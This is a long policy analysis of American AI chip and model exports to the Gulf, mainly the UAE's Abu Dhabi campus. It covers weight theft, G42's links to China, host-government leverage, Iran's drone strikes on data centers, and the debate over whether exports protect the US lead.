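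| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would require help from governments. If China's government came to believe that a model could decide the balance of power, it would surely make stealing that model a top priority. Developers would then need SL5 wherever they kept the weights.

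A building in Abu Dhabi can have the same locks, encryption and network limits as one in Texas. But American agencies cannot vet Emirati technicians as thoroughly as American ones, and the FBI cannot freely investigate a suspected spy in the UAE. To reach SL5, a developer would also have to protect the weights from the host country's intelligence service, and it is hard to see how it could do so when that service may be legally able to enter the building.

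American export rules no longer specifically control model weights, because the November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's category for them, according to Morrison Foerster. Unless a license or an agreement with Washington adds conditions, a developer can largely decide how well to protect a model it sends abroad.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping their best models at home. A data center that serves customers in the Gulf needs the models on sale, not the unreleased ones that a developer uses for its own research. Some chips can also keep model weights encrypted in memory, which makes theft harder, but a state with physical access to the machines might still succeed.

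Even a trusted recipient can leak a model. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

### Know-how

Know-how would help a rival for longer than any one model would, because it can improve every model the rival trains. A data center used only for inference exposes little of this know-how. Technicians there learn how to power, cool and connect large numbers of chips, which Chinese companies already do well.

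Joint research is riskier because it teaches the partner's engineers how to train models. In 2023 a G42 company, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras developed Jais, an Arabic and English language model, and published its weights. The UAE seeks partnerships like this partly so that its engineers can learn these skills. If those engineers later publish their methods, move to a Chinese company or work with one, the knowledge can spread without anyone breaking a rule.

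There is little public evidence of frontier know-how reaching China through the Gulf, but this is only weak reassurance because know-how can pass in conversation, which leaves no customs record. Developers can keep their most valuable methods out of joint projects and give foreign staff only the access their work requires, but they can't do much to stop people who leave from using or sharing what they remember.

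### G42's ties to China

G42 would be involved in all four routes because it will own chips, choose customers, help run the campus and employ many of its staff. It once worked closely with Chinese companies, using Huawei equipment, investing in TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and running a Covid-19 testing laboratory with the genetics company BGI.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 and its affiliates. He alleged that they had worked with companies linked to China's military and intelligence services. G42 denied the allegations. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 the newspaper reported that G42's investment fund had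 sold its Chinese holdings, including its stake in ByteDance.

G42's break with China seems real, but some doubts remain. According to Bloomberg, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, took over the fund that had held the Chinese stakes. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both Lunate and G42. If he can oversee American chips through G42 and Chinese investments through Lunate, G42's divestment is weaker evidence of the intentions of the people behind it. Removing Huawei's machines also couldn't undo whatever G42 and Huawei had already shared.

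G42 has a strong commercial reason to comply as long as it needs American chips, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is complying. Microsoft's audit rights help, though the proposed American monitoring system was still under discussion in April, and neither government has published any results.

### Leaks that need no foreign site

China has other ways to gain from American AI, such as distillation, which requires only access to a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

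Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. How much distillation helps is uncertain. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

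Someone can distill a model by sending it questions, whether it runs on a server in Iowa or Abu Dhabi. A foreign site adds to this risk only if a local reseller checks its customers less carefully than the American developer would. Accounts used for distillation are already difficult to block. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

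People have also stolen secrets from AI companies inside the United States. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while working with companies in China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology. Neither case involved a foreign data center, and both involved leaks of know-how, which are the hardest to measure.

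Washington also lets China buy some chips directly. A January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips limits China's total purchases of each product to half of what American customers buy (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its remote users. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000, which equals the UAE's reported annual limit. The UAE's chips are more powerful, but the H200s would be in China.

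### How much a partner adds

For chips, some rough comparisons help. They count each chip in the UAE as three H100s and an H200 as one.

| Possible gain for China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips through 2025, median estimate | 660,000 |
| Legal H200 purchases, if American customers bought a million | up to 500,000 |
| Smugglers take 1 percent of the UAE's chips for one year | 15,000 |
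| G42 rents out a tenth of one year's chips to Chinese companies | 30,000 |
| G42 rents out half of one year's chips to Chinese companies | 150,000 |

Even the last case involves less than a quarter of the compute that may already have been smuggled, though it would still increase the known compute of Chinese companies by about a sixth. It would also be hard to hide and would violate the November rule unless BIS licensed it. The possible losses would grow with the campus. At five gigawatts, 1 percent of its chips would be equivalent to 75,000 H100s.

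So far, the Gulf agreements have added little to China's opportunities to obtain chips. Officials who want to keep compute from China would achieve more by pursuing smugglers in Southeast Asia or reducing direct sales than by canceling the Abu Dhabi campus. Anyone who considers even small leaks from the UAE unacceptable should also find the H200 sales to China hard to defend.

Weights are different because a single theft is enough to give a rival the model. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that China steals an important model's weights from an American site, and that keeping a copy in Abu Dhabi adds a separate 5 percent chance. The total risk rises to 24 percent, most of it from the American site. If better security cut the risk at the American site to 2 percent, the copy in Abu Dhabi would raise the total to about 7 percent and account for more than two thirds of it.

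These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the true ones, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As long as American laboratories are poorly protected, a copy abroad adds little to the already high risk of theft. As developers secure their most capable models at home, a copy abroad with weaker protection would become the obvious target.

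## What host governments and their enemies could do

Unlike a thief copying model weights in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could act openly. It could tax the data centers there, demand some of the chips or, in the extreme case, take over the whole campus. The host's enemies could attack the sites, as Iran did in March 2026 when its drones hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. So far, American companies have lost far more computing capacity in the Gulf to Iran's attacks than to anything a host government has done.

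### From taxes to seizure

Suppose an American company runs a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi with 500,000 of its own chips. At the rates in the Carnegie model, the company would take in more than $20 billion a year. The host government's mildest option is a new tax. If leaving meant a year without those chips, the company would lose less by paying several billion dollars in tax than by leaving.

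Regulation could give the host more say in how the company operates. A government can require foreign cloud companies to take local partners, keep certain data in the country and share their knowledge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government bargains more easily with a company that has sunk capital in the country than with one that serves customers there from another continent.

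The host could also demand data. Brookings warns that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. If Emirati officials ordered the company to hand over a model's weights and Washington forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law. If it refused the Emirati order, police could arrest its employees in Abu Dhabi.

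The UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies" to reassure customers. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a foreign government or company would keep its data and systems under its own country's law, even in a Gulf data center. This could prevent many ordinary disputes, but it would offer less protection in a crisis because the host would still control the police and the electricity.

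A demand for some of the chips would be more serious. If the government demanded a fifth of the company's capacity, it would gain the use of 100,000 chips, and the company might agree in order to keep the other 400,000. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* warned in 2025 that the UAE could eventually gather all the chips on the campus for a single national project. This would be easiest if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented their part.

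The government could also shut the data center down. The control of utilities that lets it speed up construction also lets it cut the power. A shutdown is a more believable threat than seizure, because the government can reverse it the next day.

Seizure would probably end the partnership. Just Security suggests that Gulf states might attempt it if they came to see AI as too important to leave in foreign hands. The UAE would risk its supply of chips, its reputation as a safe place to invest, and its military ties with the United States, which has troops at Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi. As long as AI is mainly a profitable business, the UAE would lose far more than it gained. Host governments much more often press foreign investors for better terms, and Gulf states have done so before.

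### How a host's leverage grows

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company invests, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has built its mines or wells, it cannot take them away. By then the host has also learned more about the business and needs the company less. The original terms start to look too generous, and the government can insist on new ones.

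Host governments can take over industries that foreign companies build, as Saudi Arabia did with oil. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Phenomenal World, 2026) recounts that Standard Oil of California obtained the right to look for oil in the kingdom in 1933, when the country had little money and no oil industry. The company and its American partners, later known as Aramco, found enormous fields and built the wells, pipelines and export ports. The Saudi government secured half the profits in 1950. It took a 25 percent stake in 1973, raised it to 60 percent in 1974 and owned everything by 1980. The American companies accepted each step partly because they could still buy the oil.

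A seized data center would lose its value faster than a seized oil field. Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, whereas an oil field can produce for decades. If the UAE took over the campus, it would keep the land, buildings and power connections but would soon need new chips from the same American suppliers.

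Each new chip order gives Washington and the chip companies a chance to bargain again with the host. The host has the least leverage while its campus is growing and it badly wants the next delivery. It has the most leverage just after a large delivery, if it values the chips it already has more than any it might get later, which could happen if AI reaches human level.

### Is compute like oil?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that hosting a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could give a country or bloc something like the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They think even a single-digit percentage would be enough to hurt others if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. Oil history supports them. In late 1973 Arab producers withheld roughly 7 percent of the world's supply, and the price about quadrupled within months. By 2030 the full Abu Dhabi campus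 would meet about 5 percent of the expected demand for AI power.

Compute is in some ways easier to withhold than oil, because nobody can store computing time for an emergency as governments can store oil. During a chip shortage, customers who lost access to the campus could not quickly buy replacements.

However, an oil exporter doesn't need a foreign government's permission to pump the next barrel. CSIS notes that compute depends on several chokepoints, such as chips, software, energy and data centers, rather than on a single place of origin like an oil field. The UAE controls the site and the energy, while the United States has more power over the chips and software. Oil customers also had to keep dealing with the countries that had oil. But if the UAE shut down the data centers it hosts, American companies could send their next chips to Finland or Texas, and the UAE might never get the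 business back.

A shutdown could still do serious harm to a single developer. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to take 20 percent of the campus, or one gigawatt. A developer that moved that much of its research to Abu Dhabi could lose months of work, even if the American total barely changed. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not signed a lease, so the UAE did not yet have that leverage over it.

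### What Washington could withhold

Outsiders can sometimes defeat a nationalization by withholding what the host needs. After Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and Britain organized a boycott. Iran's oil exports nearly stopped, and in 1953 a coup backed by the United States and Britain overthrew the prime minister.

If a host seized American chips, Washington could restrict new exports to it. For the Emirati recipients that no longer need licenses, that would mean changing the July 2026 rule. Nvidia could stop supplying parts and software. American developers could stop sending new models, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that any version in a local data center falls behind without updates from its developer. The UAE's investments in American data centers would also serve as a kind of collateral, because Washington could freeze them.

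The UAE could not simply buy its chips from China instead. Just Security cites estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced about 200,000 AI chips for Huawei in 2024, while Huawei's first announced deployment outside China involved only 3,000. Even without customers of its own, China would have struggled to supply 500,000 chips a year, and its chips are less powerful than Nvidia's. Chinese chips will remain an inadequate substitute for some time if Epoch AI is right that Huawei's output will fall further behind Nvidia's through 2028.

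A cut-off would still take years to empty the campus of chips. If the UAE received 500,000 chips a year and retired each one after five years, it would eventually have a stock of 2.5 million. In this example, each year's chips are also 40 percent more powerful than the previous year's, and deliveries stop once the stock reaches 2.5 million.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips left | Computing power compared with the day of the cut-off | Computing power compared with a campus that still gets new chips |
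|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 million | 91% | 65% |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 78% | 40% |
| 3 | 1 million | 60% | 22% |
| 4 | 500,000 | 35% | 9% |
| 5 | none | 0% | 0% |

The campus loses only 9 percent of its computing power in the first year, because the chips it retires are the oldest and weakest. After two years it still has most of its original power, but a campus with normal deliveries would have two and a half times as much.

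A host under embargo would keep its old chips longer. Companies usually replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and a government that couldn't buy newer ones would have little reason to throw the old ones away. If a tenth of the chips broke down each year and nobody could repair them, about 1.5 million would still be running after five years.

### If the seized machines ran human-level AI

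The prospect in the table should strongly deter a host that wants a successful AI industry, but a government with a more urgent purpose might not care. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, 2.5 million chips could run five million human-level AI workers, and the chips remaining a year after the cut-off could still run four million. That would give the government plenty of time to search for flaws in an enemy's computer systems or design new weapons.

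A host that seized the chips would also need a model. If it obtained the weights of a human-level model on site, the lack of updates would matter less than it would in 2026, because the AI workers could improve the model themselves. They would probably progress more slowly than American developers, who would have more chips and experience. Without those weights, the host could run a published model, though the best of these were some months behind the frontier in late 2026. Keeping the most capable weights out of the Gulf would delay the host, though perhaps only by months.

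China could gain as well. If each of the 2.5 million chips had the power of three H100s, the campus would have more than eight times as much compute as Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025. The ratio would be smaller in practice, because China will have more compute by the time the campus is full of chips. A host that had already lost its American suppliers would have little left to lose by renting some of the campus's compute to Beijing.

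Washington would need something faster than an export ban. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer regularly reauthorizes them, which could shorten the years in the table to weeks. But the UAE would have good reason to refuse chips that a foreign government could turn off, and a hacker who broke into the mechanism might turn off American data centers too. The United States could also destroy the campus, but that would mean attacking a country that hosts American troops.

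So far the stakes are much lower. The two buildings that Nagraj reported as complete can hold only 4 percent of the planned chips, and in December 2026 American developers had no human-level model for the UAE to take.

### What the Gulf states want

Gulf rulers have their own reasons to want compute, and most of these encourage them to stay on good terms with their suppliers. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) describes AI as a hedge against the declining importance of oil. All six Gulf monarchies have published AI strategies. They hope AI will bring new industries and stronger armed forces, and that selling both energy and computing power will preserve their influence abroad.

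Phenomenal World describes Gulf investment in American AI as a form of protection money. In its account, the ruling families support a sector that is very important to the American economy and, in return, expect Washington to help keep them safe and in power.

The host governments also want to develop AI themselves. An Abu Dhabi research institute released two models in 2025, Falcon Arabic and the more capable Falcon-H1, and the Saudi company Humain has an Arabic model called ALLaM. None of these is a frontier model, so they do not threaten the American lead in capability, but building them gives local engineers experience in training models, which would make their governments less dependent on foreigners later. Vernon's theory predicts that a host starts asking for better terms once it is less dependent.

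The UAE's larger ambition is to sell AI services to other countries. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief, described these services in October 2026 as a possible Emirati export. He has said that the country's planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people, but this is an estimate of how far its network connections extend, and G42 named no foreign customers. CSIS mentions an Emirati commitment to spend $1 billion on AI infrastructure and services in Africa, as well as a G42 deal in Vietnam.

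Humain's chief executive wants 6.6 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2034, thirteen times the 500 megawatts in its 2025 announcement with Nvidia. He estimates that this would give Saudi Arabia 6 to 7 percent of the world's AI work, behind only the United States and China. Humain is also testing a voice-controlled operating system that it hopes will one day compete with Windows.

If these plans succeed, G42 and Humain will compete with American cloud companies for customers in Africa and Asia, but they would still use mostly American chips and often American models. According to Phenomenal World, OpenAI already offers its published models from Saudi data centers, and xAI will soon train its own models there. So at first the Gulf companies would be more like resellers than rivals. American cloud companies might lose some profit, but the gap between American and Chinese models would not change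 much.

The Gulf states have also kept China as an alternative partner. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has installed DeepSeek's models in its data centers, and a Saudi state company has a $2 billion joint venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to produce servers. The UAE still works with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

CSIS calls China a "viable alternative" to the United States for both countries. That is plausible for models, because Chinese developers publish good ones that anyone can download, but doubtful for large data centers, because China can export so few chips. Gulf officials can still raise the possibility of turning to China when they negotiate. If China ever made enough good chips, Washington would lose its best means of punishing a seizure.

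### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it exploded nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused more damage.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centers kept separate so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. That separation did not keep Amazon's Bahrain region running. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. The damage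 in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed the region to withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many of them using backups.

According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly blames Washington for giving Gulf data centers a military use. Iran had an interest in justifying the attack, so its statement is weak evidence of what the site did. But Iran could make the same claim about almost any large American cloud company, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell services to the Pentagon. The July rule's exemption for the Emirati armed forces could make the claim easier to believe.

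In April the Iranian armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name. They released a video with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which was a target during the war because of the American troops there.

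Soliman argued days before the war that AI infrastructure would be easier to recover than oil facilities, because companies can move work between data centers. He concluded that the United States could benefit from Gulf compute without defending it as it once defended oil. The attacks partly support him, since most of Amazon's customers moved their work. But the data centers themselves were slower to recover than Saudi oil facilities were after drones hit them in 2019. That attack cut the kingdom's production by nearly half, and Aramco restored output within weeks. Amazon's damaged sites were still mostly offline more than six months after the 2026 strikes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 2019 attack was a single event, while Amazon had to deal with a continuing war.

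Moving would also be harder for a frontier developer than for an ordinary cloud customer. A bank can restore its records on servers in another country, but a developer that loses 100,000 chips during a shortage may have nowhere to continue its work.

### What the war does to the business case

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their model to estimate what the war could cost a data center in the UAE. They stress that good data on the war's effects are scarce.

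| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | none | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | none | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | none | 0.5% of capital spending | 1% of capital spending |
| Value compared with a US data center | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The prolonged war would put the UAE sixth among the ten countries in the model. Even the short war would eliminate its advantage over the United States, though a good tax deal or Emirati investment could make up for a loss of 1.7 percent.

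Phillips-Robins and colleagues may underestimate the cost of war insurance. They cite an estimate that its price in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that buys one year, the rate is five times what they assume for a prolonged war. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold $4 billion of equipment, at $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, and insuring all of it at that rate would cost $200 million a year. Prices should fall if peace lasts, and a large company might choose to bear some of the risk itself.

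Even if insurance covered the lost chips, the company could not immediately replace them while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. The loss to the American lead could therefore be larger than the company's financial loss.

Companies have not abandoned the Gulf. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that attendees at a forum in June were told major companies "aren't going to walk away". *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements between OpenAI and Emirati institutions in November, when regional funds were reportedly also discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These deals show that OpenAI still wants Emirati customers and money, but they are weaker evidence that it wants to put its own chips within range of Iranian drones.

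### Bunkers, dispersal and building at home

The UAE is responding to the attacks by redesigning the campus. According to the Reuters report, officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. Three of Reuters' sources said the new design includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. The most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, might be built inside mountains.

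Rock and concrete protect chips well, but a data center also needs equipment outside to release heat and bring in power. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling. Because large transformers take a long time to replace, a drone costing tens of thousands of dollars could idle billions of dollars' worth of undamaged chips. Brookings doubts that a site's defenses would reliably stop long attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

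Spreading the campus over many sites would limit the damage from any one strike. An attacker able to disable two sites could shut down all of a single campus, but only a fifth of a network of ten equal sites. But the UAE would have more places to defend, and developers would find it harder to use all the chips for a single training run. Every site would still be close to Iran, and Ras Al Khaimah, one of the mountainous emirates, is closer than Abu Dhabi is.

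All the sites would also share the same internet links to other countries. According to CSIS, damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. If the UAE lost most of its connections, its data centers could still serve local users, but American researchers might not be able to use them.

Spreading sites across the UAE would not reduce the host's leverage, because one government would control them all. Spreading them among several countries helps with both the host's leverage and the threat from its enemies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor this partly for that reason, and they warn against moving another critical technology to a danger zone after the United States has spent so much to reduce its dependence on Taiwan for chips.

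Compute at home would still face some danger. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to hit bombers thousands of kilometers from the front. Distance alone therefore does not protect a data center in Texas. China and Russia could also attack the power grid with cyberweapons or, in a major war, with missiles. A single enormous campus would be an attractive target in any country.

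Even so, the most important compute is safer in the United States. Iran could not easily send a swarm of drones to Texas, and an attack there would invite far heavier retaliation than one on a warehouse in Bahrain. No foreign government could tax, shut down or seize the site. The United States can also spread its data centers across many states and power grids, avoiding most of the danger of concentrating them without sending its most valuable chips abroad.

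## The argument that exports protect the lead

The Trump administration wants American companies to sell as much AI abroad as they can, even though American compute is safer in the United States than in the Gulf. Supporters of this policy think the American lead would not last if the country kept its AI at home. They argue that foreign sales pay for American research, that customers who build on American technology find it hard to switch, and that countries will buy from China if Washington blocks sales to them. They also expect exports to strengthen alliances and give Washington leverage over its partners.

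In late 2026 Nvidia could sell every chip it made, and Huawei could not have supplied a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's. The arguments that exports bring in extra revenue and keep buyers from turning to China were therefore weak for the largest deals. They are stronger for small buyers and could become stronger for everyone once chips are plentiful.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier computer platforms. In Hugh Hewitt's radio interview *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), he said that the technologies with the biggest ecosystems win, because developers who write software for a platform create "powerful lock in". If China built the larger ecosystem, its technology and values would spread around the world. Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* quotes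 his warning that Americans will regret it if they don't "saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves".

Sacks measures success by market share. According to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, he would call it winning if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years. The United States may already have passed that mark. By Epoch AI's estimate, only about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, and American companies designed most of the chips that went elsewhere. By this measure, a chip also counts as American no matter who uses it. A ChinaTalk critique of the Gulf deals argues that access to chips matters far more than the seller's market share.

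Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has a similar goal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes him in July 2025 as wanting "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack", meaning everything from chips and cloud services to models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell to China as well. According to ChinaTalk's summary of a 2025 interview, he thinks America would lose the race if someone took Nvidia's market or built an alternative to CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, so his support is not strong evidence for it.

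In *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Janet Egan (2025) makes a more careful case. She would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and sell other partners enough compute for less advanced work. Her main precedent is 5G. Huawei installed its equipment around the world before Western governments recognized the risks, and the company still accounts for about 30 percent of telecommunications equipment. Removing Huawei's equipment has been slow and expensive. Congress approved another $3 billion in late 2024, and the British company BT expected to spend about $646 million over five years. Egan fears that countries would find Chinese AI infrastructure at least as hard to remove, and that Beijing could use it for spying, coercion or censorship.

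### Paying for research

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that leaning too far toward control would cut American companies off from major foreign markets and probably slow AI development. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them were outside the United States.

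Much of that income does not depend on offshoring, because a customer in Brazil can pay to use AI that runs in a data center in Texas. Exporting chips adds revenue only if Nvidia would otherwise sell fewer of them. The 500,000 chips a year that the UAE may reportedly import would cost about $20 billion at $40,000 each, or roughly 5 percent of the revenue analysts expected Nvidia to earn in its current fiscal year. While chips are scarce, other buyers would take those chips if Washington refused the UAE.

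More bidders can still push up the price of chips. Nvidia would then have more to spend on research, but American developers would pay more for compute. Nvidia also doesn't seem short of research money, given how much it has returned to shareholders.

The argument would be stronger if chips became plentiful and money ran short. According to ChinaTalk, one of the main points in dispute is whether the big technology companies can afford every available chip. If they can, Gulf money adds little, but if they can't, it matters a great deal. Once the memory shortage ends, foreign orders could determine whether some factories get built.

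### What ties a customer to American technology

Models are the easiest part of an AI system to replace. Egan accepts this, and ChinaTalk notes that a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, shows how fast users can switch. According to Lawfare, Chinese models with published weights rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching simple, so a bank or a ministry would probably switch more slowly.

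Nvidia's chips are harder to replace, at least for training. Beijing has encouraged Chinese developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia's. They do so partly because of Nvidia's CUDA software and partly because Nvidia's chips are better. The same developers increasingly use Chinese chips for inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models. A partner country that mostly wants to serve local users could also switch to Chinese chips if it could get them.

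Egan expects today's choices to last for decades, because few countries would want to replace entire data centers. That is probably too long, because chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, and the owner can change suppliers each time it replaces them. A country that bought American chips in 2026 could fill the same building with Chinese ones in 2031, though it might have to adapt the cooling and rewrite some software.

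Cloud services can bind customers tightly because their data, security systems and daily work come to depend on the provider. Institute for Progress' *America’s AI Exports Program* argues that clouds run by American companies create more "stickiness" than hardware sales alone. But customers can still leave. According to Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), France kept its national health data on Microsoft's cloud through years of controversy over whether the US government could access it, then moved to a French provider.

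By this reasoning, Washington should prefer that American companies own and run the data centers they build abroad. Selling chips to G42 ties the UAE less closely to the United States, because G42 could use them to run a Chinese model. CSET sees benefits in the Gulf agreements but warns that without proper oversight they could produce an AI network that was American "in name only".

Kratsios and Sacks also describe the policy differently. In New Delhi, Kratsios told potential customers that the United States was not seeking to lock them in. American companies would build the infrastructure, he said, and "it's yours". That is a good sales pitch, but it undercuts Sacks's reason for selling, because purchases do less to protect American companies' future market when customers can easily leave.

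### What China could supply

China makes far too few AI chips to replace American supply. The Carnegie Endowment estimated China's 2025 output at 1 to 4 percent of American production, and Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 is no higher. By the rough calculation above, the UAE's reported allocation is about 5 percent of Nvidia's sales, so Huawei probably couldn't fill that order even if it sent the UAE every chip it made.

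The Straits Times reports that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, blaming a shortage of components. DeepSeek's planned purchase alone is more than fifty times the size of Huawei's first announced deployment abroad, which involved 3,000 chips. Exporting chips therefore leaves fewer for China's own developers.

Huawei might be able to supply a smaller country than the UAE. It was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt in 2026. If a government wanted 5,000 chips for a national data center, Huawei could supply them, since the order would be only about 3 percent of the number DeepSeek is buying. Just Security expects China to combine the few chips it can export with other digital infrastructure and generous state support. Egan notes that many countries have accepted inferior Chinese technology when the alternatives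 were too expensive or too complicated to obtain. Turning away a small buyer could therefore well help Huawei, while turning away the UAE would mostly leave the UAE waiting for chips.

The Diffusion Rule annoyed some governments, but most of them could still have bought American chips under it, up to a cap. That cap, about 50,000 H100s per country, was more than Huawei could easily have offered to many countries at once.

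In the longer term, Sacks expects Huawei to use its sales in China, the world's second-largest chip market, to expand and then export cheaply all over the world. Part of this is already happening. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate the country's AI server market. By early October, Huawei's Eric Xu had said that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei plans a new chip in 2027 and another in 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before.

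It is doubtful that Huawei can make enough of them. American export controls stop it from buying the latest memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Huawei has begun designing its own memory but has said little about how much it can produce.

Sacks wanted to slow Huawei down by selling China older Nvidia chips such as the H200, which would take revenue from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on CUDA. But he acknowledged that Beijing seemed unlikely to let the chips in, because it wants to be independent. CNAS (2025) instead recommended promoting American exports while restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment, so that China would have less to sell abroad. Controls on memory and equipment probably do more to keep Huawei out of foreign markets than a sale to Abu Dhabi does, because they limit every chip Huawei makes. If those controls failed,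 customers who had bought American chips in 2026 could switch suppliers when the chips wore out.

### Chinese models without Chinese chips

Chinese models can spread without any chip exports, because anyone can download the published ones and run them on American chips, as many American companies do. The Record reported on November 20, 2026, that the Republican chairs of two House committees had found both startups and large companies adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs' examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

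Selling chips to a company in Riyadh won't make it choose an American model if even a company in San Francisco, with every American model available, picks a Chinese one. By Sacks's measure, the United States could win the chip market and still lose much of the model market. Chinese models running on Nvidia's hardware would then spread the values he worries about. Egan notes that DeepSeek's R1 model already showed signs of Chinese censorship.

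How hard a model is to replace depends on how it is used. A programmer can redirect a chatbot's questions to another model in minutes, but a company that has customized a model and built products around it has to test and adjust everything again. This difference can reconcile the claim that models are easy to replace with the House chairs' warning that removing Chinese models from American businesses later could take years. American models could become hard to remove in the same way.

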